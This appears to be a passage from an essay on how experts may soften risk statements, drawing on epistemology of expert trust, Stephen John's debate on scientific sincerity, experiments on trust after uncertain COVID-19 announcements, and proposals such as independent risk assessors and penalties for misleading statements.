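All these checks assume that a layperson can tell better experts from worse ones. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic and listed five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other professional appraisals, interests and biases, and past success.

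A novice often can't judge experts' arguments directly, but has some evidence about who knows more if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves several unanswered. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can read the letters between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley and notice which questions each left open. Goldman warns, however, that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practised debater.

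He thinks past success may be the best guide, because predictions that only experts can make often become easy to check. Only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Past success is a less useful guide for catastrophes. If a laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic, it would more likely than not run for over 600 years without starting one, and an expert who called it perfectly safe would have an excellent record. A listener would have to judge experts on smaller forecasts, such as how often laboratory workers become infected, and hope that those who do well are as good at predicting catastrophes.

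Goldman admits that novices will have the most trouble with a bias that affects a whole discipline, because the other experts and the people who award credentials share it. He suggests, for example, that researchers competing for funding might habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. Fear of regulation could also bias a whole field. His list is therefore less useful when everyone in a field has the same reason to play down the risks than when the field is divided.

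### Whether scientists should say what they believe

Softening is a fault only if scientists ought to report their beliefs. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) summarises his account, in which the public learns from scientists in two steps, neither of which depends on the speaker's private beliefs. People assume that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only what meets scientific standards, and they accept that whatever meets those standards is worth believing.

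An IPCC spokesperson may therefore properly state a consensus that he or she privately doubts, and a scientist whose belief rests on unreviewed data should often keep it quiet. John is also wary of openness, because many people have an idealised picture of research and may lose trust when they learn that scientists can be stubborn or quarrelsome, even if stubbornness is sometimes useful. He thinks a falsely precise figure could sometimes lead listeners to true beliefs that an honest range would not, since they may take any admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

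His point about sincerity fits some of the cases here. David McAllester helped report an AI panel's overall view while being more worried himself, and a report on a group's opinion should not simply give the chair's. But his point wouldn't excuse an insincere "we do not believe" in a paper such as the one on covid's origin, because those words are explicitly about the authors' own beliefs.

Moore (2018) calls John's position communicative paternalism and compares it to a defence of how doctors treated patients in the 1950s, though he finds the case "at first glance, quite persuasive". Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the idea that experts may lie or conceal things to sustain public trust. Figdor argues that John overlooks how people choose which institutions to believe from among many competitors, including companies, campaign groups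 and television channels, so science has to earn priority over them. For that reason, she thinks sincerity, transparency and honesty still matter, at least in journalism, through which most people hear about science.

Another objection is that if officials know experts feel free to mislead them for good ends, they have to discount everyone. By the same arithmetic, a truthful expert's reassurance then lowers their estimate of the chance of a serious hazard only to 0.21, instead of 0.09. The practice helps only while officials are unaware of it, and leaks and lawsuits make it hard to keep secret.

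John's view wouldn't justify softening risk statements to escape regulation either. He would replace the requirement of sincerity with a rule against "wishful speaking", a phrase modelled on wishful thinking. A virologist who calls an experiment safe because a ban would be inconvenient is basing the claim on a wish, which seems to break both John's rule and the ordinary rule of sincerity.

### What happens to trust when people find out

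Experts would have a practical reason to offer false certainty if it earned them lasting trust. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a study of 328 British adults in November 2020. Half of them read an imaginary announcement in which a government representative confirmed that a covid vaccine was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

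Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, so the confident announcement did not raise trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the single figure, by a modest third or so of a standard deviation. Admitting uncertainty gave some protection even though 40% was outside the announced range. In a larger experiment with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz and colleagues found that reporting a range did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. It also partly protected confidence when the results were disappointing but within the range.

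Admitting a definite drawback can hurt a speaker's cause more than admitting uncertainty. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans in which openness about a vaccine's negative features made people trust the authorities more but accept the vaccine less. Officials who care only about short-term vaccination figures therefore have a reason to be vague, as do scientists who care only about an upcoming vote on regulation.

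People don't always notice when someone has left information out. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 vaccine-hesitant people chose which of several messages they found most trustworthy. About 28% chose one that gave both benefits and harms as plain numbers, and 29% chose one that gave only the benefit, as a percentage reduction in risk. Fewer, 19%, chose a message that gave the benefit as a percentage reduction and the harms as plain numbers. Leaving out the harms did not make the message less trusted, which fits the suspicion that omission is the safest way to soften a risk statement.

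These experiments concern mistaken or incomplete announcements, not the discovery that scientists privately believed something else. The East Anglia emails are a closer case, although the inquiries found no deception. *Climategate, public opinion, and the loss of trust*, based on an American survey from the weeks after the emails appeared, found that the emails significantly reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. By June 2010 only about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the affair, and 9% said it showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*. The scandal did limited damage to trust in scientists as a whole, but the people who lost trust were probably already the most opposed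 to regulating emissions.

*Lying increases trust in science* (2025) concludes that, because openness about bad news can reduce trust, lying may at present be the best way to raise it. The paper recommends instead teaching people that science is fallible, so that they stop expecting only good news. A review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, offers some support for this approach, citing evidence that explaining that research is normally tentative stops readers from finding a tentative result less credible.

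### Separating assessors from practitioners

A more direct remedy is to let only people who don't do the research assess its hazards. The United States did this for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Change has been slower in biology, where NIH still funds much of the research whose containment it oversees.

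Outsiders usually know less than experts, but an honest outsider's assessment can still be useful. Suppose an independent assessor gives reassurance with probability 0.8 if a hazard is minor and 0.3 if it is serious, while an expert would do so with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 if reporting honestly. If the chance of a serious hazard starts at 0.3, the assessor's reassurance lowers it to 0.14, but reassurance from an expert who softens half of all warnings into reassurances lowers it only to 0.21. A warning from the assessor raises the chance to 0.6, and one from the expert raises it to 0.77. An official would do best to give more weight to the assessor's reassurances and the expert's warnings.

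Giving risk assessment to people outside the field creates its own biases, since regulators expect blame for accidents but seldom for research that never happened. In a small field, the assessors may be former practitioners who hope to return. Assessors also depend on practitioners for data, which is why NIH could not settle its dispute with EcoHealth without the notebooks from Wuhan. A right to inspect the original records is probably more useful than formal independence without that right.

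Some easier changes would help even where nobody outside the field is qualified to judge the risk. Panel organisers could collect each member's estimate confidentially before the panel meets and publish the whole range, so that readers could see any worried minority that a summary of the "overall" view would leave out. The organiser of an open letter could state how many people declined to sign. Committees could ask witnesses in advance which result would change their minds.

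Penalties for misleading statements are a stronger measure, and California now applies them to large AI developers. They need to cover exaggeration as well as softening. If only understatement is penalized, cautious lawyers will turn many reassurances into warnings. Once half of the reassurances have been changed, a warning should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious hazard only to 0.41, when it could have raised it to 0.77.
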